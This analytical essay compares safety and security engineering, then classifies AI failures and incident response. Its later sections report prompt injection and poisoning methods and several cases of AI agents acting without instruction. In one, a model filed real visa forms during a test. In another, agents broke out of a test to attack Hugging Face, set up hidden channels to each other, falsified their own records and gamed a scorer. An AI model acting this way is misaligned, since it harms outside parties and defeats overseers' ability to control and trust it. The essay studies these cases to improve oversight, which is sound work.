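At Germanwings, a security measure endangered safety. In the *Triton* attack of 2017, intruders broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In such plants, the safety system is separate from the computers that run the process and exists only to shut the process down if, say, pressure or temperature becomes dangerous.

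In June 2017 part of the plant shut down unexpectedly. Engineers examined the safety equipment and treated the shutdown as a malfunction. In August several safety controllers shut the plant down again, and investigators found malware, later called Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' programs. The intruders had stayed in the network between the two shutdowns.

The intruders had reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Each controller had a physical key switch, and staff had left it in the position that allowed changes to the program. A mistake by the intruders seems to have exposed them. The controllers run several processors side by side and compare the results. When the malware made the results differ, the controllers shut the plant down, as designed.

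US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute. The prosecutors said the malware was designed to let the plant run in an unsafe state while appearing normal, which could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas. Nobody has established publicly whether the attackers meant to cause such harm at the time or were preparing for a later occasion.

The first shutdown is the clearest evidence against complete separation. Engineers looked for a fault because they expected faults, and a security team that heard only about suspected attacks would have had no reason to investigate. A rule that both teams examine any unexplained failure of a safety system might have exposed the intruders two months earlier. The key switch also belonged to neither field alone, because leaving it in the wrong position risks an accidental change to a program and gives an attacker a way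 in.

However, the safety system's fail-safe design also defeated the attack, at least on that occasion. The designers could decide that the plant should stop if the processors disagreed, without needing to know why they disagreed.

### Airliners with false positions

Satellite navigation interference is harder to classify as a safety or security problem. *Jamming* drowns out the weak signals from GPS and similar satellites, and *spoofing* replaces them with false ones, so an aircraft's computers calculate the wrong position or time. Much of the interference comes from armed forces trying to stop drones and missiles near war zones. They interfere on purpose, but the airliners affected are often not the target.

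Six countries around the Baltic told ICAO that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. Sweden's transport agency received 733 reports by late August that year, compared with 55 in all of 2023. The disruptions varied widely in seriousness. Airliners have other ways to navigate, including ground beacons and sensors that track the aircraft's own movements, so most crews can continue safely.

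The greater danger is that false positions spread to other equipment. Modern ground-proximity warning systems compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the terrain. After spoofing, the system may give a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising miles above the ground, and false warnings can continue after it has left the spoofing area. Pilots may then distrust the system or switch part of it off.

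Airlines can't make an army switch off its transmitters, and pilots need instructions for responding to false warnings that diplomats can't provide. In April 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia because its approach procedures there depended on GPS and interference had prevented two of its aircraft from landing. It resumed the flights about a month later, once the airport had a procedure that used ground beacons, which also work if a GPS receiver breaks down. This supports Fiebig's view that engineers should plan for the loss of a function whether an attacker or an ordinary fault causes it.

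### STPA-Sec on a cockpit door

Engineers can look for such problems before anything goes wrong. William Young and Nancy Leveson developed STPA-Sec for this purpose, basing it on Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes the method as focusing on controlling a system's vulnerabilities rather than avoiding threats. STPA-Sec follows the same steps as STPA, the safety version, but at the end analysts also consider deliberate causes.

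The cockpit door is a small example. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, in this case the deaths of the people on board. They then list the dangerous states that could lead to those losses. In one, someone who means harm can reach the controls. In another, nobody at the controls is able and willing to fly safely, and the people who could can't get in.

They then draw the *control structure*, which shows who controls what and how each controller learns the result. The pilot controls the lock with the switch and watches the door on a camera. The cabin crew can use the keypad to ask for entry, and its lights show whether the pilot has refused. The airline decides who knows the codes, and the regulator sets the rules for the airline.

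Next, the analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA-Sec provides four possibilities: someone fails to take the action, takes it when doing so causes harm, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analysts look for accidental and deliberate reasons why each might happen. For the action "lock the door", the result might look like this.

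| How locking could be unsafe | An accidental cause | A deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot doesn't lock the door against an intruder | The camera has failed, and the pilot thinks a colleague is outside | A hijacker forces a flight attendant to say that all is well |
| The pilot locks the door when a colleague needs to get in | The pilot is confused through lack of oxygen | The pilot wants to crash the aircraft |
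| The pilot locks the door too late | A meal trolley holds it open | An attacker waits for a pilot to come out, then runs in |
| The door stays locked for too long | The pilot disables the keypad for five minutes, then collapses | The pilot disables the keypad again each time it comes back on |

The second row describes Germanwings. STPA-Sec makes analysts consider this case even if they designed the door with only hijackers in mind, though filling in the row is easy in hindsight. They can then write a requirement that someone fit to fly must always be able to reach the controls. This conflicts with the requirement that a pilot must be able to keep out anyone who has learned the code, and STPA-Sec provides no way to decide which should take priority. The BEA knew about this conflict in 2016 and did not recommend changing the door.

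Evidence that STPA-Sec improves security is limited. When Young and Leveson introduced it, they reported promising case studies but were still waiting for a formal comparison with specialists using traditional methods. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) cites a comparison on self-driving vehicles, in which STPA-Sec was stronger on people and organisations, while a rival method, CHASSIS, focused more on information flows and what an attacker might do. An analyst worried about a skilled intruder might therefore want to use both.

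### Why the sums can't simply be merged

Joint analysis becomes harder once it involves probabilities. Engineers draw a *fault tree* to work out how small failures combine into a large one, and security analysts draw similar *attack trees*. Suppose a tank can overflow in two independent ways, with chances of 10 and 5 percent. In a fault tree, the chance of an overflow is 0.10 + 0.05 − (0.10 × 0.05), or 14.5 percent.

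Suppose the same figures are an attacker's chances of success by two different routes. Kolb and colleagues explain that an attack tree uses the higher figure, 10 percent, on the assumption that the attacker takes the best route. Removing the 5 percent problem would cut the risk of an accidental overflow from 14.5 to 10 percent but leave the attacker's chances unchanged.

Some methods put failures and attacks in one tree and treat them alike, so that engineers can keep using their existing tools. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but note that such a tree can't be used to study trade-offs between safety and security. None of the 14 methods introduced new features for representing how safety and security interact, and the survey describes this interaction as "still ill-understood".

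### Security rules for aircraft and airlines

Under aviation's recent rules, safety and security specialists work separately but must exchange results. The US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish matching standards, DO-326A and ED-202A, for protecting aircraft from what they call intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. EASA accepts ED-202A as a way to meet security requirements it introduced in 2021. The FAA long set such requirements case by case, but in 2024 it proposed adding them to its general rules.

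A manufacturer following the standards first defines which systems it has to protect and how outsiders could connect to them. Security engineers then take the dangerous outcomes and their severity from the safety assessment and ask whether an attacker could cause them. If false data could make an aircraft uncontrollable, for example, the outcome is catastrophic whatever the cause. Since an attack isn't a random event, the security engineers estimate how difficult it would be, add protection where an attack seems too easy, and test that protection. The safety engineers have to check that the protection doesn't introduce a new hazard.

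Sharing the severity ratings keeps the safety and security teams from working with different understandings of the same aircraft. However, the standards cover malware and forged data but not jamming, so an aircraft that meets them can still lose satellite positioning near a war zone.

The EU's Part-IS rules apply the same idea to organisations. They have covered aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports since October 2025, and airlines, repair companies and air traffic control since February 2026. Each organisation must identify and reduce information security risks that could affect aviation safety, and detect and respond to incidents. It must report serious incidents and vulnerabilities to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about them. An airline can build all this into its existing safety management system.

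Part-IS covers security only where it affects safety. Stolen credit card numbers, for example, are outside it unless the same intrusion could endanger a flight. This gives the security team and the safety managers a shared subject without merging their departments. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent incidents, and because such incidents are rare, it may take years to find out.

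### Separate, merged or coordinated

The strongest argument for full separation is that people talk more freely to an investigator who has no power to punish them. Separate teams can also become more expert and keep secrets better. Aviation's safety record shows that separation is compatible with very good results, but not how much separation contributed to them. The Triton and Germanwings cases show what each team can miss when it makes assumptions about the other's field.

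Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argues for merging the two. She proposes a definition that includes both, reasoning that people choose definitions and should choose those that lead to the best solutions. In a hospital, for example, one team could look for the cheapest way to protect patients from both ransomware and power cuts.

The case for managing safety and security together is persuasive for design but much less so for investigation. A merged office would have to promise confidentiality to a pilot who made a mistake while helping to prosecute one who committed a crime. There is also little evidence on results, because most studies of merged methods apply them to examples instead of tracking whether real organisations suffer fewer losses.

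The remaining option is to analyse safety and security separately and resolve conflicts together. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) shows how this could begin. In its example, the safety argument for a building requires an emergency door, and the security argument requires a lock on that door that opens only for people who identify themselves. Both requirements refer to the signal that controls the lock. Anyone comparing the requirements can flag the shared signal as a possible conflict and ask people from both sides to resolve it.

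This approach keeps the specialists' knowledge and brings the trade-off to someone who can make it. The BEA did something similar in its investigation, sharing its evidence with the judicial authorities but reaching its own findings. DO-326A and Part-IS are also close to this approach.

But a shared decision can still be wrong. The US team that assessed cockpit doors after September 2001 included pilots, flight attendants, airlines and designers, and it weighed safety against security. Its conclusion may even have been right, given what it knew about hijackers, but leaving the assumption about pilots unexamined for so long was a mistake. The LAM crash gave regulators a reason to reopen the question 16 months before Germanwings. They might have kept the door and still acted sooner on pilots' mental health.

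Premise 5 is therefore right about criminal investigation, confidential reporting and secret information, which need separate people and rules, but wrong about decisions on how to build and run a system, because the same lock, patch or network serves both safety and security. Someone has to be responsible for the combined result, record which risk they accepted, and review it after an event like the one in Namibia.

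## Which AI failures resemble accidents and which resemble attacks

Someone who has to fix a failed system needs to know whether the cause will adapt to the fix, as an attacker might. The answer is usually clear for a cracked turbine blade or a stolen password, but it often isn't for AI systems, especially agents. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and taking actions. For example, a chatbot that logs in to an airline's website and buys a ticket is an agent, but one that only recommends a flight is not. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes agents that log in on a user's behalf and finish a chain of steps without pausing for approval, so one bad instruction can quickly reach real data.

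Intent separates safety from security well enough when people are involved, but it is an awkward test for software because people disagree about whether an agent can intend anything. Premises 2 and 3 suggest a more practical test, whether the source of the failure adapts to the fix. An attacker does, unlike a malfunction. An agent that takes an action nobody told it to take has no attacker behind it, but it may look for another route when someone blocks the first.

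### A misread abbreviation

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise doctors' letters. Some doctors write "d/c", which can mean "discontinued" or "discharge". One letter says that a patient's blood thinner was d/c, meaning discontinued, but the summary lists it among the medicines to take after discharge. The patient's own doctor could then prescribe it again.

Staff check 10,000 summaries and find 40 with errors about medicines. In 30 of them, this abbreviation caused the error. The hospital changes its letter-writing software so that doctors must choose one of the two full words. Those 30 errors disappear and the other 10 remain. Fixing one abbreviation doesn't make the others more confusing, so premise 2 holds.

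The fix could still have side effects. If the developer retrained the model instead, it might make new mistakes, and doctors who hear that errors have fallen may check the summaries less carefully. Cook's warning that remedies create new ways to fail applies here, but nothing in the letters or the model is searching for a way around the fix.

### An instruction hidden in an email

People attack AI systems in several ways. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request to get around the model's safety rules. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. An attacker can also *poison* a model by planting material in its training data, sometimes to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

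Suppose a company's agent reads emailed invoices. A criminal sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to forward recent contracts to an outside address. The company adds a filter for that wording, so the criminal rewords the text, and later moves it into an attached file. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites a study in which people who adapted their attacks got past all 12 defences tested.

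The company would do better with a limit that works whatever the email contains. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, want the company's ordinary access system, rather than the agent's instructions, to decide which records the agent can fetch, according to Help Net Security's summary of their advice. They also warn against letting one agent read sensitive data, read untrusted material and communicate with outsiders. If the invoice agent can't send anything outside the company, rewording the hidden text won't get the contracts out. The criminal might still try to make the agent change a supplier's bank details.

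Attackers who poison training data adapt more slowly. Once training has finished, the backdoor they planted stays as it is, much like a defect in a turbine blade. To adapt, they have to poison the data for a later model or find another way to attack this one.

### A real visa form

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an action that a model took without instruction, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The company was testing the model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

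The event began like an accident, with a web page that didn't load, but the model then found its own way to continue. Nobody had hacked it or told it to use the real website. Whether a fix would work depends on how persistently an agent searches for other ways to continue.

Suppose a developer runs a similar test 1,000 times, and the practice form fails to load in 20 runs. The test computer has four unintended routes to the real website. One kind of agent tries one route at random and gives up if it is closed, while another keeps trying routes until one works. The table gives the average number of runs in which each kind of agent would file a real form.

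| Fix | Agent that tries one route | Agent that tries every route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Close one route | 15 | 20 |
| Close two routes | 10 | 20 |
| Close three routes | 5 | 20 |
| Close all four routes | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the routes open, but repair the practice form so that it fails in only two runs | 2 | 2 |

Each closed route prevents some of the first agent's failures, as each repair does in aviation. The second agent's failures continue until every route is closed, because it moves to the next easiest route, like the attacker in the earlier example. Real agents probably fall between the two, and the same agent may search harder on one task than on another.

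The last row has no equivalent for a criminal. A thief breaks in because the data is valuable, but the agent went to the real website only because the practice one was broken. The developer can remove that reason by repairing the form and give the agent an approved way to report that it is stuck. A sensible developer would also close the routes, since other parts of the test will eventually break.

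The developer can also retrain the agent, which no company can do to a criminal. But training against detected failures can leave undetected ones, so detecting fewer failures doesn't prove that the agent has stopped misbehaving.

Several agents interacting can produce failures that are harder to trace. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, says agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, created a "religion" and new malware that no designer intended. It argues that nobody can trace such events to one compromised agent or detect them by monitoring agents one at a time. If so, fixing one agent might accomplish little, because the others would go on interacting.

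### Why copies of a model fail alike

A model's behaviour depends largely on its *weights*, the numbers set during training. A developer can run thousands of copies with the same weights, and every copy has the same faults from training. If one copy misreads "d/c", the others are likely to misread it too, in every hospital that uses the model.

This makes one copy a poor check on another. If nine out of ten letters that mislead one copy also mislead the other, the second copy catches only a tenth of the first one's errors. This is a common-cause failure, as when two control channels run the same faulty software.

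A different model is a better check, though not an independent one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared many models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

Copies of a model share the same tendencies but don't always act alike. Developers usually set a model to generate its words partly at random, and each copy works on different material, so an event as odd as the visa applications may happen in only a few runs. An attacker can still exploit the shared tendencies, because a jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on many others.

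Developers who run a model on their own servers can correct a fault on all of them at once, as other cloud providers can, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* describes ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in which agents act without instruction. Three US agencies published it on 16 October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the cybersecurity agency.

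"Super intelligence" here means AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that on 29 September the president ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or "SI", and defined it as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the order does not assume that AI is that capable.

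According to National Law Review, a *control incident* is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. These measures can be explicit or implicit, so a developer needn't have told the model in writing not to file real visa applications. Hoefer adds that an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

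A *control near miss* is an event that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. This definition is narrower than the one in the EU's NIS2 directive, which could cover every phishing message that a filter stops. An agent that requests a blocked website once and gives up might not qualify, while one that tries a dozen ways around the block probably would. People could easily disagree about what was reasonably foreseeable, so two developers could report very different numbers of near misses from similar tests.

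The agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the incident. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. But a control incident need not involve a break-in. The guidance's examples include an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, contacts outsiders without permission or moves physical machinery in ways its operator did not allow.

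"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. The agencies treat actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, so they don't regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition therefore excludes the invoice agent that obeys a criminal's hidden text but appears to include the model that filed real visa forms. It also excludes the misread abbreviation, because a wrong summary doesn't compromise any of the hospital's controls over the model.

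The agencies advise organisations to design controls on the assumption that AI agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities without being instructed to. Security teams make the same assumption about intruders.

### Evidence and root causes

An AI developer can often rerun a model that failed, while air crash investigators can't fly a destroyed aircraft again. The agencies therefore recommend preserving the model's weights, its checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the test environment, as far as an investigation needs them. They also ask for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that let investigators reconstruct what the agent did, which tools it used and the reasoning it wrote down. The logs should include actions that the controls rejected, because otherwise an agent that tried three closed routes before finding an open one would look as if it had stumbled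 on the open one.

Before restarting the agent, the organisation should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the recorded steps. This is a good test for an agent that repeats the same steps, but a weaker one for an agent that searches for other routes, because the replay covers only the route taken the first time. Rerunning the model may also fail to reproduce the incident. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop warned that AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, which complicates forensic work.

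An agent with enough access could alter a log, whereas an aircraft doesn't edit its flight recorder. The guidance recommends keeping agents away from monitoring software and logs, and treating their output as if it might contain an attack on the monitor. People should verify the important facts, and any model that helps them should come from a different family than the one under investigation. Because copies may share faults, investigators should also look for the same failure in similar agents, and operators should pause those agents.

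The guidance also asks organisations to establish the root cause rather than only repair the vulnerability that the agent used, according to the Russian-language news report *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). After the visa applications, an organisation that repaired only the vulnerability might block the State Department's website. In a fuller inquiry, it would ask why the practice form didn't load, why the test gave the model access to the live internet, and why the model was still filing real forms in August after doing so in May. These are contributing factors rather than a single root cause.

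For failures during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which means recovering in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour that led to the incident nor makes future problems harder to detect. Aviation has no close equivalent, because aircraft do not learn from repairs.

### NIST's plan for two kinds of incident

The October guidance covers only actions that AI agents take without instruction, mainly while organisations train and evaluate highly capable agents. NIST also plans to update Special Publication 800-61, its general advice on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, gives a reason to update it, arguing that such frameworks don't adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. An organisation that can't tell how far an AI failure has spread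 may shut down far more than it needs to.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories for NIST's work. The first covers attacks on AI, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft, and the second covers harm from AI's misuse or malfunction. MeriTalk reports that NIST is now considering a Part A of the updated publication for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines for either part.

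The table compares this plan with the October guidance and with the test of whether the source responds. Where the published accounts don't mention an example, the table classifies it using the definitions.

| Failure | Does the source respond to a fix? | October guidance | NIST's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model misreads an abbreviation | No | Outside the definition | Possible Part B |
| An attacker hides instructions in an email | Yes, the attacker adapts | Counts as instructed | Part A |
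| An attacker poisons training data | Yes, though usually only for later models | Counts as instructed | Part A |
| A criminal uses a model to plan a crime | Yes, the criminal adapts | Counts as instructed | Possible Part B |
| An agent files a real form during a test | Possibly, if the agent searches for another route | Control incident | Possible Part B |

Part B would combine failures that need different remedies. A hospital can measure how often a model misreads letters and expect the figure to remain useful for some time, but a developer that blocks a criminal's account should expect the criminal to open another. Raunak and Cihon also list "reward hacking" as a malfunction, alongside false statements. In reward hacking, a system exploits a flaw in its scoring to earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Once someone fixes that flaw, the system may exploit another, so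 it can behave more like the agent that tries every route.

Grouping these failures by whether the AI is the target or the source of the harm still helps decide who should respond. If an attacker steals a model, the company's security team knows roughly what to do. The team may know much less about how to handle an AI's wrong medical summary, where the first step is to find the patients whose doctors relied on it.

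### Victims and mixed cases

TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the October guidance is written for the companies that run the agents and leaves out the organisations that the agents harm. The article is by a co-founder of Mitiga, a security company with an interest in the subject. He counts about 30 reports of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that about half reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He argues that the event was an intrusion for them, whatever the developer called it.

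He is right that the definition does little to help a victim. The State Department couldn't have told from an incomplete application whether it came from a person, a hijacked agent or an agent acting without instructions. He also notes that the guidance's monitoring advice for developers covers the model, its supporting software, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The victim's own login records also matter as evidence because the agent didn't write them.

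The guidance does ask developers to notify the parties they affect, and a narrow document for AI developers can't also be a manual for everyone else. The exclusion of prompt injection is harder to defend in practice. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays an argument from an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. He points out that responders usually don't know during an incident why an agent acted, but they do know which account it used, what that account could do and what it did.

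Some cases would remain mixed even after investigation. Suppose a hidden instruction tells an agent to fetch a file, and the agent finds that it lacks permission. Without being told to, it then uses a password it came across in another document. The agent chose this method of reaching the attacker's goal. The definition depends on who directed "the action", so investigators could call the attempt to fetch the file instructed and the use of the password uninstructed.

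Classifying an event too early can also affect who hears about it. *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a security vendor's comment in Global Security Mag, describes how OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised channel to communicate with one another. According to the vendor, OpenAI first classed the incident as misaligned model behaviour rather than a security incident, so it became public only when researchers published their findings. Engineers at the Saudi plant hit by the Triton malware had also treated the first shutdown as a fault. Responders can avoid part of this problem by cutting off an agent's access and saving the evidence before they decide what kind of failure it was.

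### Whether AI safety and AI security are one field

Researchers disagree about how closely the fields of AI safety and AI security should work together. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) start from the problem that attackers can still break language models trained to behave safely. They argue that the two fields developed separately and use basic terms inconsistently, and that people who manage AI risks need both perspectives. They propose a shared framework without merging the fields.

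Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, are more concerned with keeping the fields distinct. They complain that people use the two terms interchangeably, and they define each field and list its research topics separately. But they accept that a security breach can cause a safety failure, and vice versa, so they differ from Qi and colleagues mostly in emphasis.

The vendor quoted in Global Security Mag argues more firmly that the two problems need separate controls, because tests of *alignment* (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) show nothing about what the model can technically reach. Anthropic's visa case supports the point about testing, since a test of the model's behaviour would not have revealed the open connection to the live internet. It does not support the call for separate controls, because one network restriction could have stopped both that model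 and an agent acting on a criminal's hidden instructions.

Governments have tended to group AI accidents and attacks together. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that earlier advice on agents from CISA, the NSA and allied agencies listed both a larger attack surface and "behavioral misalignment". In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, similarly uses "AI incident" for both unintentional failures, such as discrimination, and intentional ones, such as data poisoning.

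The strongest reason to keep some separation between the fields is that safety testers measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, while security testers measure whether an attacker can make it fail. Their findings about the same model can differ and both be right. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in a million possible wordings of a request. Ordinary users don't search for such wordings, so a million of their requests will produce about one dangerous answer. An attacker who tries three million wordings at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly.

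Neither measurement quite fits an agent that searches while it works, because it doesn't choose actions at random but isn't necessarily trying to do harm. One response is to borrow security's assumptions for safety work. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested safeguards on the assumption that the model might deliberately try to get around them, without claiming that current models were doing so. A safeguard that passes such a test should also cope with an agent that is merely persistent, provided the testers were at least as good as the agent at finding gaps.

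This favours a joint team for designing and testing controls, but investigating a failure still requires both kinds of specialist. After a prompt injection, investigators have to trace the hidden text and anticipate what its author will try next. After an AI does something nobody instructed it to do, they have to examine the task, the test environment and the model's training, most of which only the developer can see.

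## Investigating and reporting AI incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders examine part of the evidence about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Their inquiry is probably the closest thing AI has had to a crash investigation.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program. The company meant the agents to work offline and alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on its servers, collected passwords and downloaded four private code repositories.

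### Three inquiries

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026).

The victim's records also helped identify the source. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

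OpenAI's own inquiry was the largest. The company brought in outside lawyers and hired CrowdStrike, among others, to assist them. The lawyers Woods and colleagues interviewed often use this arrangement to keep findings out of court, but OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August that included details embarrassing to the company.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) released a separate 91-page report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

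### What the outsiders could see

The investigators worked mainly from transcripts, each of which records one agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then another 200 when the investigators asked for more.

To estimate how much of the attack was missing from the transcripts, the investigators took 15 messages about it and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found three, and OpenAI found six after searching harder. A larger check of about 300 messages suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

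After the investigators reported this, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They sampled 100 messages from the board and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. Another six probably came from agents in the set. The investigators discovered from this larger collection that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which they would have missed if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

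OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, choosing the dates and agreeing to seven questions, one of which it had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, or whether its planned repairs would work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Either way, the period excluded the first warning signs in May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

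### Compared with a crash investigation

| Feature | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The NTSB | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
| People | Sometimes more than 100 specialists | Three |
| Time | A year for the Washington collision | Four weeks from agreement to publication |
| Evidence | Investigators take charge of the wreckage and recorders | OpenAI supplied data on request |
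| The company's role | Checks the facts but takes no part in the analysis | Commented on drafts and could remove non-public information |
| Causes examined | Equipment, people, management and regulators | The agents' behaviour and the test they were taking |
| Recommendations | Public, though not binding | Repairs were outside the agreed questions |
| Use in lawsuits | The law bars the report from suits for damages | No comparable protection |

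The first row matters most. If the NTSB had investigated the Washington collision under OpenAI's terms, it could have explained what the pilots and the controller did that night, but it could not have asked why the helicopter route was there.

The power to remove information seems to have done less damage. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admit that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB, by contrast, doesn't need an airline's goodwill to investigate that airline's future crashes.

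A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's, by law if necessary. That criticism is fair if this was the whole independent inquiry, but less fair if it was a first stage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants a second stage, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies address it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner. The NTSB also publishes early findings, but it has to follow them with a full report, which nobody is required to do in this case.

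### What the two reports say about causes

Both reports start with tasks that the agents could not do. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

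OpenAI names two further factors. It had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be very persistent, and messages from other agents drew each new agent away from its own task. OpenAI also found in training records that the model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and for probing systems outside its task, and that both behaviors had increased during training. These are contributing factors in the aviation sense. Even a persistent model would have had little reason to join in if its task had been solvable, and without the message board, a model with an impossible task would have had to cheat alone.

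The reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make a cheat look like an honest answer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or attempts as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

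The remedy depends on what the agents were trying to do. Keeping the answers somewhere safer would help much less if they were trying to deceive the scorer than if they were trying to get the answers. The agents had worked out how to produce the winning answers within hours of setting up the board. They kept going because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they got the answers.

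The agents generally knew they were acting outside their task. One refused to take part and a few limited what they did, but most carried on. The investigators' search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Ignorance of the rules is therefore a poor explanation for the agents' behavior, and a clearer instruction might not have changed much.

### Whether the repairs held

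OpenAI had already tried to fix part of the problem before the attack. On 5 July, after an outage, its staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. Early the next day, agents reached the internet again by another route, and by the afternoon they had a new message board.

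The persistent agent in the visa-form example behaves this way. OpenAI had also trained some of these agents while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so they may have learned from the first failure that such routes exist.

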